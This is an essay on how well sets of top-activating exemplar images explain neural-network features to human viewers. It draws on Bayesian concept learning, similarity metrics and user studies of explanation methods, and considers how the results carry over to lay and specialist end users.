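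Suppose a viewer sees four different photographs of Dalmatians and starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the feature responds to Dalmatians (10 images in the dataset), to spotted things (50 images) or to dogs (100 images). The Dalmatians belong to both of the larger groups. The likelihood is (1/10)⁴, or 0.0001, for "Dalmatians", 625 times smaller for "spotted things" and 10,000 times smaller for "dogs".

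| Hypothesis | After one Dalmatian | After four Dalmatians | After three Dalmatians and a spotted leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 76.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Spotted things | 15.4% | 0.16% | 100% |
| Dogs | 7.7% | 0.01% | 0% |

The four photographs of Dalmatians look much alike, so their exemplar variability is low. After seeing them, the viewer is almost certain that the feature responds to Dalmatians, even if it responds to spots. With nine Dalmatians, "Dalmatians" would be about two million times as likely as "spotted things". Adding a single leopard would leave "spotted things" as the only possibility, because a leopard belongs to neither of the other groups.

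If the feature does respond only to Dalmatians, the viewer is right to be confident and low variability has done no harm. But the four photographs would look the same if the feature also responded to other things.

People seem to treat a narrow set of examples as evidence for a narrow concept. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes an experiment in which people saw a few numbers and judged which others belonged to the same concept. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, people thought numbers more than two or three beyond the highest or lowest example probably didn't belong. That is roughly the distance between neighbouring examples, so people used the spacing to decide how far the concept extended.

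People don't follow the size principle exactly. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people obeyed it more often when they were explicitly told that the examples came from the category in question, but still not consistently. An ideal learner would be 99.8 per cent certain under the model's assumptions, but a real viewer would probably be less certain.

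Psychologists also disagree about how seeing more examples affects learning, and Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) note in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of how people sort items into categories differ on this point from the leading models of how people generalise. A viewer who sees one set of exemplars and has nothing to compare it with is generalising, so results from sorting tasks, such as those with dot patterns and rocks, may not apply.

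### Top images are not a random sample

The size principle assumes that the examples are a random sample from the concept, but top-activating exemplars are not. If the feature responds to spots in general but Dalmatians have the highest contrast, the top four exemplars could easily all be Dalmatians.

A viewer who knew this would draw a much weaker conclusion. Four spotted things picked at random would all be Dalmatians only (10/50)⁴ of the time, or 0.16 per cent, so a viewer who assumes random sampling quickly dismisses "spotted things". Suppose instead the viewer thinks that the four strongest images for a spots feature would all be Dalmatians 20 per cent of the time, and the same for a dog feature. The probability of "Dalmatians" is then 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 71 per cent. If the viewer thinks that the strongest images would certainly be Dalmatians for all three kinds of feature, the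 images provide no evidence, and each hypothesis stays at one in three.

Researchers could therefore make an explanation less misleading, without changing its images, by telling viewers how the images were chosen. A caption could state that, of 50,000 images, these nine activated the feature most strongly, and that the feature may also respond to very different ones. Fernbach's result gives some reason to expect viewers to take this into account, though not necessarily in full.

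### Which property an image is there to show

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking how an example can stand for something. Catherine Elgin calls this relation exemplification, and her standard illustration is a paint company's sample card. The card has a colour, a shape and a size, but it exemplifies only the colour, because that is the only property it both has and refers to. A customer who knows how sample cards work ignores the card's shape and size.

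On this theory, an image can explain what a classifier or a feature does only if the viewer can tell which of the image's properties is being exemplified. A photograph of a stingray doesn't show which property that is, so viewers rely on what they know about the world. If a model has learned to recognise robins from a watermark in the corner of the photographs, someone who sees those photographs will probably assume it recognises them by their red breasts.

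Elgin calls whatever helps the viewer choose "stage setting." In a field guide to birds, for example, the artist leaves out the foliage and adds small arrows pointing to the markings that distinguish a species. A heatmap helps the viewer only partly, because it marks a region rather than a property.

Variation among the images also helps the viewer see which feature is meant. If nine photographs show spots on dogs, leopards, ladybirds and dresses, the spots are the obvious common feature, even without an arrow pointing to them. If all nine show Dalmatians on lawns, they also share paws, tails and grass, so the intended feature is less clear. By this argument, low exemplar variability makes an explanation worse.

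### Variation that helps and variation that hurts

A good argument for average similarity scores is that they detect a kind of variation that doesn't help anyone learn a concept. Much of the variation among real exemplars comes from features with several unrelated meanings, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and car fronts.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about variation in different things. Variation helps the viewer when the images share the property that the feature responds to and differ in everything else, but it hurts when that property varies too. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics makes the related point that colour is useful for telling lemons from limes but not cars from trucks. Someone who sees cars in many colours can work out that colour doesn't matter.

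This is one of three explanations the institute gives for why variety helps. The second is that varied examples represent the real world better because they include unusual cases. The third is that varied training forces learners to reconstruct their memories. Reconstruction is unlikely to matter for exemplars because they stay on the screen while the viewer thinks.

An average similarity score mixes the two kinds of variation together. Suppose an encoder's vector for an image has one part for the relevant property and another for everything else, with the relevant part making up a share w of its squared length. If r is the average similarity between the images in the relevant property and b their average similarity in everything else, then

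average similarity = w × r + (1 − w) × b.

The table shows four sets of exemplars for a feature that might respond to spots, with w = 0.3:

| Exemplars | Similarity in spots (r) | Similarity in everything else (b) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Spotted dogs, leopards, ladybirds and dresses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Spotted and plain dogs on a lawn | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
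| Unrelated photographs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The unrelated photographs correctly score lowest. But the mixture of spotted and plain dogs scores far higher than the varied spotted things, although only the latter would teach a viewer about spots. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the most informative set along with the useless photographs.

Changing the encoder would change w but not solve the problem. An encoder that gave spots 90 per cent of the weight would score the varied spotted things at 0.82 and the mixed dogs at 0.18, as it should. But a researcher would have to know in advance that the feature responds to spots to choose that encoder, and would then not need the exemplars.

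Heatmaps might help approximate the distinction. Researchers could compute how similar the images are inside the highlighted regions and, separately, outside them. High similarity inside and low similarity outside would suggest that the images share the relevant feature and little else. Dreyer and colleagues already crop exemplars to the relevant part before computing clarity, which covers the first measurement. Measuring similarity outside the regions would flag a set of nine Dalmatians that all stand on the same lawn. This approach couldn't separate properties that occupy the same region, though, since a crop of a Dalmatian's flank shows both spots and short fur.

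Even a perfect version of this score would not capture the effect of the order in which people see the exemplars, because a similarity score is the same for any order. Gorman describes an experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues (2008) in which people learned two categories of lines that varied equally in length. The lines in one category appeared in order, with only small changes from one to the next, and those in the other appeared in random order. People put an in-between line into the randomly ordered category more often, presumably because the larger jumps made it seem more varied. Viewers usually see all nine exemplars together in a grid, so the effect may be smaller there, but the arrangement of the images could still affect how people interpret them.

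### Choosing more informative examples

The Dalmatian example suggests which images would help a viewer most. A leopard that strongly activates the feature rules out "Dalmatians" and "dogs". A Labrador that doesn't activate it also rules out "dogs", because a dog feature should activate on it. A teapot that doesn't activate it rules out nothing, because none of the three hypotheses includes teapots. The forced-choice test uses the images that activate the feature least as its contrast. These will often be like the teapot, so near misses like the Labrador would be far more informative.

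Images that activate the feature moderately can be useful too. If the leopard activates it half as strongly as a Dalmatian, the leopard won't appear among the top nine images. But a viewer who sees the leopard with its activation printed underneath can learn that spots matter and that something else about Dalmatians activates the feature more.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) developed a more systematic way to choose such images, called MMD-critic. It selects prototypes, which are typical examples that together summarise a set of data, and then adds criticisms, which are examples from the same data that the prototypes represent poorly. For the spots feature, the method might choose two or three Dalmatians as prototypes and a leopard and a ladybird as criticisms. The researchers would have to run it on all the images that activate the feature to some degree, because the top nine might not include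 a leopard.

As with the parrots and the foliage, this kind of selection would get a worse similarity score. A researcher trying to improve the score would remove the leopard, which is the image that lets the viewer settle the question.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*. They compared four methods that explain a classification by showing the training examples that influenced it most. Three kept returning the same few outliers, ambiguous images that are hard even for a person to classify and reveal little about the image being explained. The fourth, RIF, suppresses outliers. On photographs of dogs and fish, with five examples per explanation, RIF's examples had an average similarity of 0.76 to the image being explained, compared with 0.52 and 0.54 for two of the other methods.

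The researchers then trained a spam filter on text messages with rules built into the labels, for example that every message in French is spam, and checked that the filter had learned them. A good explanation for a French message should include other French messages, whether they follow the rule or break it. For the two methods with the lower similarities, 80 and 75 per cent of the examples were relevant to the rule in this way. For RIF it was 30 per cent, because RIF had suppressed outliers, including the rule-breaking messages that would have revealed the rule. The study shows that choosing examples for their similarity can remove evidence that a viewer would need, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that viewers would have spotted the rule.

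The outliers were also a problem because they were usually irrelevant. Nematov and colleagues recommend using them only for ambiguous cases that they help explain. The same applies to criticisms. Adding a leopard to a set of Dalmatians is useful if the feature responds to spots, but an image that activates the feature for an unrelated reason will confuse the viewer unless the display presents it as a second theme.

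Microsoft reaches a similar conclusion in its guidance on explaining AI systems to users by example. It recommends diverse examples that illustrate several dimensions of similarity, and advises against redundant ones. It also warns that the criteria for similarity may mean nothing to users, and that users can get too many examples as well as too few. The guidance concerns examples that resemble a user's own input, not exemplars of a feature, and Microsoft presents no experiment to support it. Still, by this guidance most of a set of nine near-identical images would be redundant, even though the set would get an excellent similarity score.

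Microsoft also suggests starting with a small set and letting people ask for more. This could reconcile much of the evidence from psychology. The viewer would first see three or four similar images, which make a theme easy to find even for someone who knows nothing about the feature. They would then see images that differ from these in everything except the relevant property, and finally some near misses. Braithwaite and Goldstone's second experiment supports this order, since a short lesson on what to look for helped people learn from varied problems. Low exemplar variability would therefore be a good criterion for the first few images but a bad one for the rest.

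## Whether results from study participants carry over to end users

How much viewers can learn from a set of examples depends partly on what they already know, so it matters who took part in the studies. Most participants were crowd workers who had passed attention checks or practice trials. They looked at everyday photographs and usually judged one feature at a time. The radiologist and her patient look at scans and need an explanation of a whole diagnosis, which may depend on dozens of features.

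End users also differ in what they want from an explanation, even when they use the same system (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021, *EUCA*). A house seller might use an explanation of a price estimate to raise the value of her house, while an estate agent might want to know why the estimate differs from his own. Jin and colleagues worked with 32 lay people to develop a toolkit of twelve kinds of explanation that require no technical knowledge. Three of the twelve use examples: similar cases, typical cases, and cases that would have led to a different result. Top-activating exemplars most resemble the typical cases, so even a clear set may not show the seller what she could change.

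### Colour maps and eyesight

Viewers must be able to see an explanation before they can interpret it. Labarta and colleagues tested this part of their CUE model with heatmaps in three colour schemes. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer range from blue to red, and Cividis was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. The researchers recruited 455 people on Mechanical Turk, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness.

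Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one of three methods and decided whether the classifier's prediction was right. They also rated their confidence, how much effort the task took and how efficiently they could work. The table shows the gap in these ratings between people with and without an impairment. A positive number means people with an impairment had the worse experience.

| Colour scheme | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
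|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| All three combined | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The combined gap of 0.35 for effort means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the impairment would report more effort about 67 per cent of the time.

Labarta and colleagues conclude that Cividis, the accessible scheme, made the gaps worse, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With groups of 377 and 78 people, gaps as large as those for Cividis would have p-values far below one in a million. The published p-values are between 0.0003 and 0.0016, which would fit a comparison with about a quarter as many people, perhaps twenty of them with an impairment. In a group that small, the difference between Cividis and BWR could easily be due to chance. The finding that people with an impairment had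 a harder time overall is much better supported.

The two groups were equally accurate, but this is weak evidence about whether eyesight matters, because hardly anyone could do the task. Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. If an explanation doesn't help people with good eyesight, people with impaired eyesight can't do much worse. Participants seem to have accepted about 70 per cent of the right predictions and 67 per cent of the wrong ones, and their average reported confidence was 73 per cent. Inexperience was not an obvious cause of the low accuracy, since 58 per cent of participants claimed intermediate or advanced experience with explainable AI and only 13 per cent claimed none.

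Exemplar variability doesn't show whether colour-blind users can see what the exemplars have in common. Suppose a feature responds to red berries among green leaves. An encoder may produce very similar embeddings for nine full-colour photographs of them, while a viewer who can't easily tell red from green sees only foliage. Researchers could partly correct for this by simulating colour blindness in the images before computing the score, but they would still have to check that the resulting score predicts what colour-blind people can see.

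### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

An end user often needs an explanation to decide whether to believe the model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods for this use with nearly 1,000 participants. Two of them, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers that explain their predictions through prototypes, which are small patches of training images. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each bird species. To classify a new photograph, it looks for regions that resemble the prototypes, adds up the weighted similarity scores for each species, and picks the species with the highest total. Its explanation amounts to "this part of your bird looks like that part of a bird in the training set", which is close to explaining a feature by its exemplars.

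In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the right one. Kim and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The same correction for guessing, (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, suggests that the explanations let participants identify the right prediction without guessing on about one trial in five.

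Participants never saw the names of the predicted categories, so they had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they already knew. This is a fair test of the explanations, but an unusual situation for a user. A birdwatcher who reads "Least Auklet" can check the prediction against her own knowledge, so the explanation only has to add to what she knows.

When participants in the studies of prototype methods rated how well each patch matched the region that the model had paired it with, they often disagreed with the pairing. Those pairings were based on the classifier's own measure of similarity, whereas exemplar variability usually relies on a separate encoder, which may match human judgement better. But Pach and colleagues found agreement between an encoder and human judges on sets of whole photographs, and pairs of feathered patches are harder to compare.

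Kim and colleagues had to simplify the explanations before they could test them. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, which overwhelmed people in the pilot studies. In the final version, participants saw the model's path up to the last two steps and made only those two decisions themselves. For ProtoPNet, the researchers left out the similarity scores and weights. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and sorting the patches by species change the process that the explanation is supposed to show. It also argues that detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, since people interpret the scales differently.

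The first objection is correct in that participants judged something other than the real explanation. But showing the scores would have let anyone in the four-way task pick the prediction with the highest total without looking at the birds. People who struggle with two decisions would probably not do better with ten. The simplified test is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well users without special training would cope with the full explanation.

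### How many concepts a person can take in

A user also has to combine the parts of an explanation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains a classifier's prediction of "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for a sofa. Each concept has a clear name, but the list is hard to follow, and few people would guess why sky counts toward "bedroom".

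In one experiment, 125 people on Mechanical Turk worked with explanations of different lengths. They recognised an average of 71.7 per cent of the concepts in an image when the explanation used eight concepts, and 56.8 per cent when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, although existing methods may use hundreds or even thousands. That limit reflects what participants would tolerate, and the drop in recognition suggests that fewer than 32 would work better.

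Errors on single concepts add up. If a viewer recognises each of eight concepts 71.7 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, she will recognise all eight about 7 per cent of the time (0.717⁸). She may not need all eight, since the bed has nearly three times the weight of any other concept in the bedroom example. But a study that tests one concept at a time would report about 72 per cent without measuring how often viewers recognise all the concepts together.

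Exemplars take up even more of a viewer's attention than names do. An explanation based on eight features with nine photographs each would show 72 photographs, and the viewer would have to find eight themes before weighing them. Average similarity doesn't change with the number of features, so eight very coherent sets score as well as one equally coherent set.

The participants also predicted the classifier's output, and were right 64.8 per cent of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60.0 per cent with example images. Individual results varied so widely that this difference means little. If half of the 125 people had used each kind of explanation, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasonably conclude that the concepts offered little or no advantage over examples.

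### What people prefer and what helps them decide

People often like example images more than other explanations. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed Mechanical Turk workers an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 answers across four kinds of data. For images, participants chose the example-based method in 89.6 per cent of the comparisons that included it, and the runner-up, a heatmap method called Grad-CAM++, in 50.8 per cent of its comparisons.

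The example-based method showed the training images whose activations in the network were most similar to those of the new image. These examples often matched the new image even in the position and size of the object. This supports the intuition that people are comfortable with similar images, but the study measured only preference. Jeyakumar and colleagues also warn that their results don't show that any method is inherently superior.

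People can even dislike an explanation because it is accurate. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane. People would rather see the plane highlighted. But if the classifier relies on the sky, the heatmap shows something a user badly needs to know, and showing matching photographs of planes instead would hide it.

Their results for heartbeat recordings are even harder to interpret as evidence of understanding. Participants chose the example-based method 84.8 per cent of the time, although the researchers assumed that the average participant couldn't read such recordings. For the attention check, the researchers gave participants the correct diagnosis and asked only whether the model had got it right. A cardiologist might also prefer examples, but for different reasons.

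In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured participants' decisions as well as their opinions. The 33 participants, all staff at an American national laboratory, identified leaves from ten species with help from a classifier that was 71 per cent accurate. On each trial, they saw a leaf and the classifier's suggestion, and chose whether to follow the suggestion. Appropriate trust meant following a correct suggestion or rejecting a wrong one. Since 20 of the 27 suggestions in each condition were correct, someone who followed every suggestion would have made the right decision 74 per cent of the time.

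All the example-based explanations increased appropriate trust. They showed training examples near the boundary between species, either as photographs of the leaves or as charts of the 14 measurements that the classifier used. People made nearly all the right decisions with photographs but did considerably worse with charts, even though the charts were more faithful because the classifier used only the measurements.

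Photographs that the classifier never used helped people judge it because participants could compare the new leaf with labelled examples of the candidate species and work out the answer themselves. Yang and colleagues accept that their participants couldn't have understood the classification process, but argue that they didn't need to. This is enough for a user who only wants the right species, but not for one who has to find out whether the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, because she would learn about leaves rather than the classifier.

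The layout that participants found easiest to understand also did not always lead to the best decisions. With charts, they rated a simple grid easiest to understand but made better decisions with a tree that showed how the examples were related. With photographs, they again found the grid easiest, but the layout made little difference to their decisions.

In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 per cent more accurate, even though the explanations had barely helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. If a hospital asked its patients whether they wanted exemplars next to a diagnosis, they would probably say yes, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the exemplars helped.

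The more recent *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of evidence from the same 25 people. They used a tool that takes a user's written interpretation of a chart and adds annotations or a second chart to help check it. The charts explained predictions made from medical measurements, not images. Eighty-four per cent of participants called the additions very helpful. When participants had missed an error in a statement, the additions led them to it 56 per cent of the time. The study had no comparison group that only looked at the first chart again, so participants might have found some of these errors anyway.

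### Viewers with more knowledge

The studies so far provide more evidence about the effect of knowing machine learning than about the effect of knowing the subject. Yang and colleagues compared 16 people who analysed data or had a background in machine learning with 17 who didn't, and found no clear difference in the quality of their decisions. The non-experts were, if anything, more confident. Borowski and colleagues also found that familiarity with convolutional networks didn't help on the forced-choice test. In Yang and colleagues' study, participants' self-rated knowledge of leaves made no clear difference either, but with 33 people the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the laboratory staff who took part probably included few botanists.

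Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, deliberately recruited people with different levels of both kinds of knowledge. Their 24 participants ranged from beginners to experts in machine learning and in birdwatching, though all had an academic or research affiliation. In sessions of about 90 minutes, each participant tried twelve mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, based on heatmaps, concepts or prototypes. Some were static, and the rest had one of three interactive tools:

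- Filtering hid or showed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Overlays linked image and words, so that moving the pointer over a region brought up the name of the bird part, and moving it over a name marked the place.
- Counterfactuals let participants edit the bird, for example by changing a red wing to a blue one, and see how the prediction and the explanation changed.

Participants preferred overlays to static explanations and rated them the easiest way to connect the pixels to meaningful parts of the bird. Overlays might also help with heatmaps on exemplars, but an overlay needs a name to display, and exemplars are often shown because nobody yet knows what the feature responds to. An overlay could still label the parts of the animal, whose names are known in advance, and leave the viewer to work out which of them matters.

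Half of the 24 participants found the counterfactuals overwhelming. There were six parts to edit with two options each, which made 64 possible birds, and one edit could change several things in the explanation at once. In 61 of 72 trials, participants coped by making one change at a time and undoing it before trying the next. Those who knew little about either birds or machine learning had particular trouble. But 20 of the 24 found counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used them to correct their reading of a static explanation that had confused them.

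Despite these reactions, participants' ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between the four formats. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that interaction could mislead people who keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe. They didn't measure whether anyone became better at predicting the model or catching its mistakes, so the study mainly indicates what people find manageable. It does show that the display can change how easily people take in an explanation while the underlying images, and therefore their exemplar variability, stay the same.

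Researchers could choose different images for different viewers instead of changing the display. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Suppose a classifier sorts objects into red cubes, red cylinders, orange cubes and orange cylinders. A viewer who goes by colour alone will confuse red cubes with red cylinders, so she needs examples that differ in shape, while a viewer who goes by shape needs examples that differ in colour. No fixed set of images will be equally useful to both, whatever its exemplar variability.

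I-CEE represents what a viewer knows as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept that matters to the classifier, estimated from how the viewer labels some images. This gives a simulated viewer, g. For a training image x with the classifier's label y and a heatmap e, the method computes

score = g(y | x) − g(y | x, e),

and shows the images with the highest scores. If the simulated viewer gives the classifier's label a probability of 0.7 from the photograph alone and 0.3 after seeing the heatmap, the image scores 0.4. The idea comes from research on learning, which has found that people learn most from a correction when they were confident in the wrong answer.

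Rong and colleagues tested I-CEE with 100 people on Prolific, half of whom saw images chosen by I-CEE and half images chosen by an earlier method. After studying 20 images, participants predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new ones. I-CEE improved their accuracy by 11.5 per cent on road signs, but made no significant difference overall on four similar species of seabird. The researchers point to the six test images that the classifier got wrong, where the I-CEE group predicted the classifier's answer 46.3 per cent of the time and the other group 40.3 per cent, a difference of about a third of an image per person.

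The experiment didn't really test whether explanations should fit what each person knows. Rong and colleagues decided in advance that their simulated viewer could distinguish only two of the four categories, and they first had participants study just two so that everyone would think like that viewer. Everyone in the I-CEE group then got images chosen for the simulated viewer. The result for road signs suggests that choosing images to correct a known misunderstanding can help, but it doesn't show whether researchers can measure a real radiologist's misunderstandings well enough to choose images for her.

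### Specialist images

Exemplars also depend on which images the researchers search. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two general collections of labelled photographs. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. One neuron seemed to detect pool tables when they used the first collection and horses when they used the second. The explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but a plaything and a road with the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the dataset in a language model.

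Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection that resembles the images the model was trained on. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the exemplars would then be chest X-rays too, which most participants in the studies above couldn't have interpreted. A lay viewer shown nine of them would see grey ribcages and might well call them similar. A radiologist would ignore the ribs, because every chest X-ray has them, and look for what distinguishes these nine from other chest X-rays.

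The encoder, like a lay viewer, could fail to distinguish between chest X-rays. Suppose it has learned mostly from everyday photographs and gives any two chest X-rays an average similarity of 0.85. Nine exemplars of a feature that responds to a small fracture might score 0.86. That is high compared with the scores for everyday photographs, but nine random X-rays would score about 0.85. On a scale where random X-rays score 0 and identical ones score 1, the exemplars would score only 0.07. This low score might mean that the feature has no theme, or only that the encoder doesn't detect the fracture, which a radiologist could find obvious in all nine.

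The existing results with lay people therefore can't establish how clinicians would do. Clinicians may recognise themes that neither the encoder nor a crowd worker can detect, but they also have firm expectations about what should matter in a scan, which could lead them to the wrong theme. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly say it is unclear how far their own results from identifying birds apply to medical diagnosis.

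### Metrics as a filter

The differences between participants and end users also support an argument for computed scores. Participants in these studies had instructions, a task simplified to fit the time available, and often practice and feedback, advantages that most users lack. Researchers also usually removed the results of people who did badly on the checks. If people can't understand a feature under these conditions, a busy patient who glances at the same images is unlikely to understand it. A score that reliably identifies such features could rule them out without another study, even if a good score doesn't show that a feature is legible.

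Suppose a model has 1,000 features, of which 300 are legible to end users, and a filter keeps 90 per cent of the legible features and 40 per cent of the others:

| | Legible | Not legible | Share legible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Kept | 270 | 280 | 49% |
| Rejected | 30 | 420 | 7% |

Of the features this filter rejects, 93 per cent are illegible, while about half of those it keeps are legible. Researchers would still have to test the 550 remaining features with people, but they would avoid nearly half the testing and lose few legible features.

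There is some evidence that computed scores can work this way. When Zimmermann and colleagues picked the features with the lowest Machine Interpretability Scores, new participants did worst on those features. The case for exemplar variability is weaker, because filtering on it would also reject broad concepts such as "ball". If the filter in the example rejected 120 legible features instead of 30, 22 per cent of its rejections would be mistakes. A filter should therefore use a low threshold, or combine similarity with a score that compares the exemplars to images that don't activate the feature.

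The argument also depends on end users having no abilities the participants lacked. That is plausible for patients and most other lay users looking at everyday images, but not for radiologists. A specialist might recognise a feature that crowd workers can't interpret, so a filter based on lay judgements could remove the features most useful to specialists. A filter for specialists would have to be tested with specialists, who could start with a sample of the rejected features, since nobody would otherwise look at those again.

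Filtering causes another problem when the user needs a particular decision explained. A researcher who wants some readable features to study can discard the rest, but the discarded features still affect the model's output. Suppose five features contribute 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the evidence for a diagnosis, and the filter removes the second and the fourth. The patient sees three clear sets of images accounting for 65 per cent of the evidence and isn't told that the rest is missing. The display could state how much of the evidence comes from features it doesn't show, and a doctor who saw that figure would know to look further before relying on the explanation.
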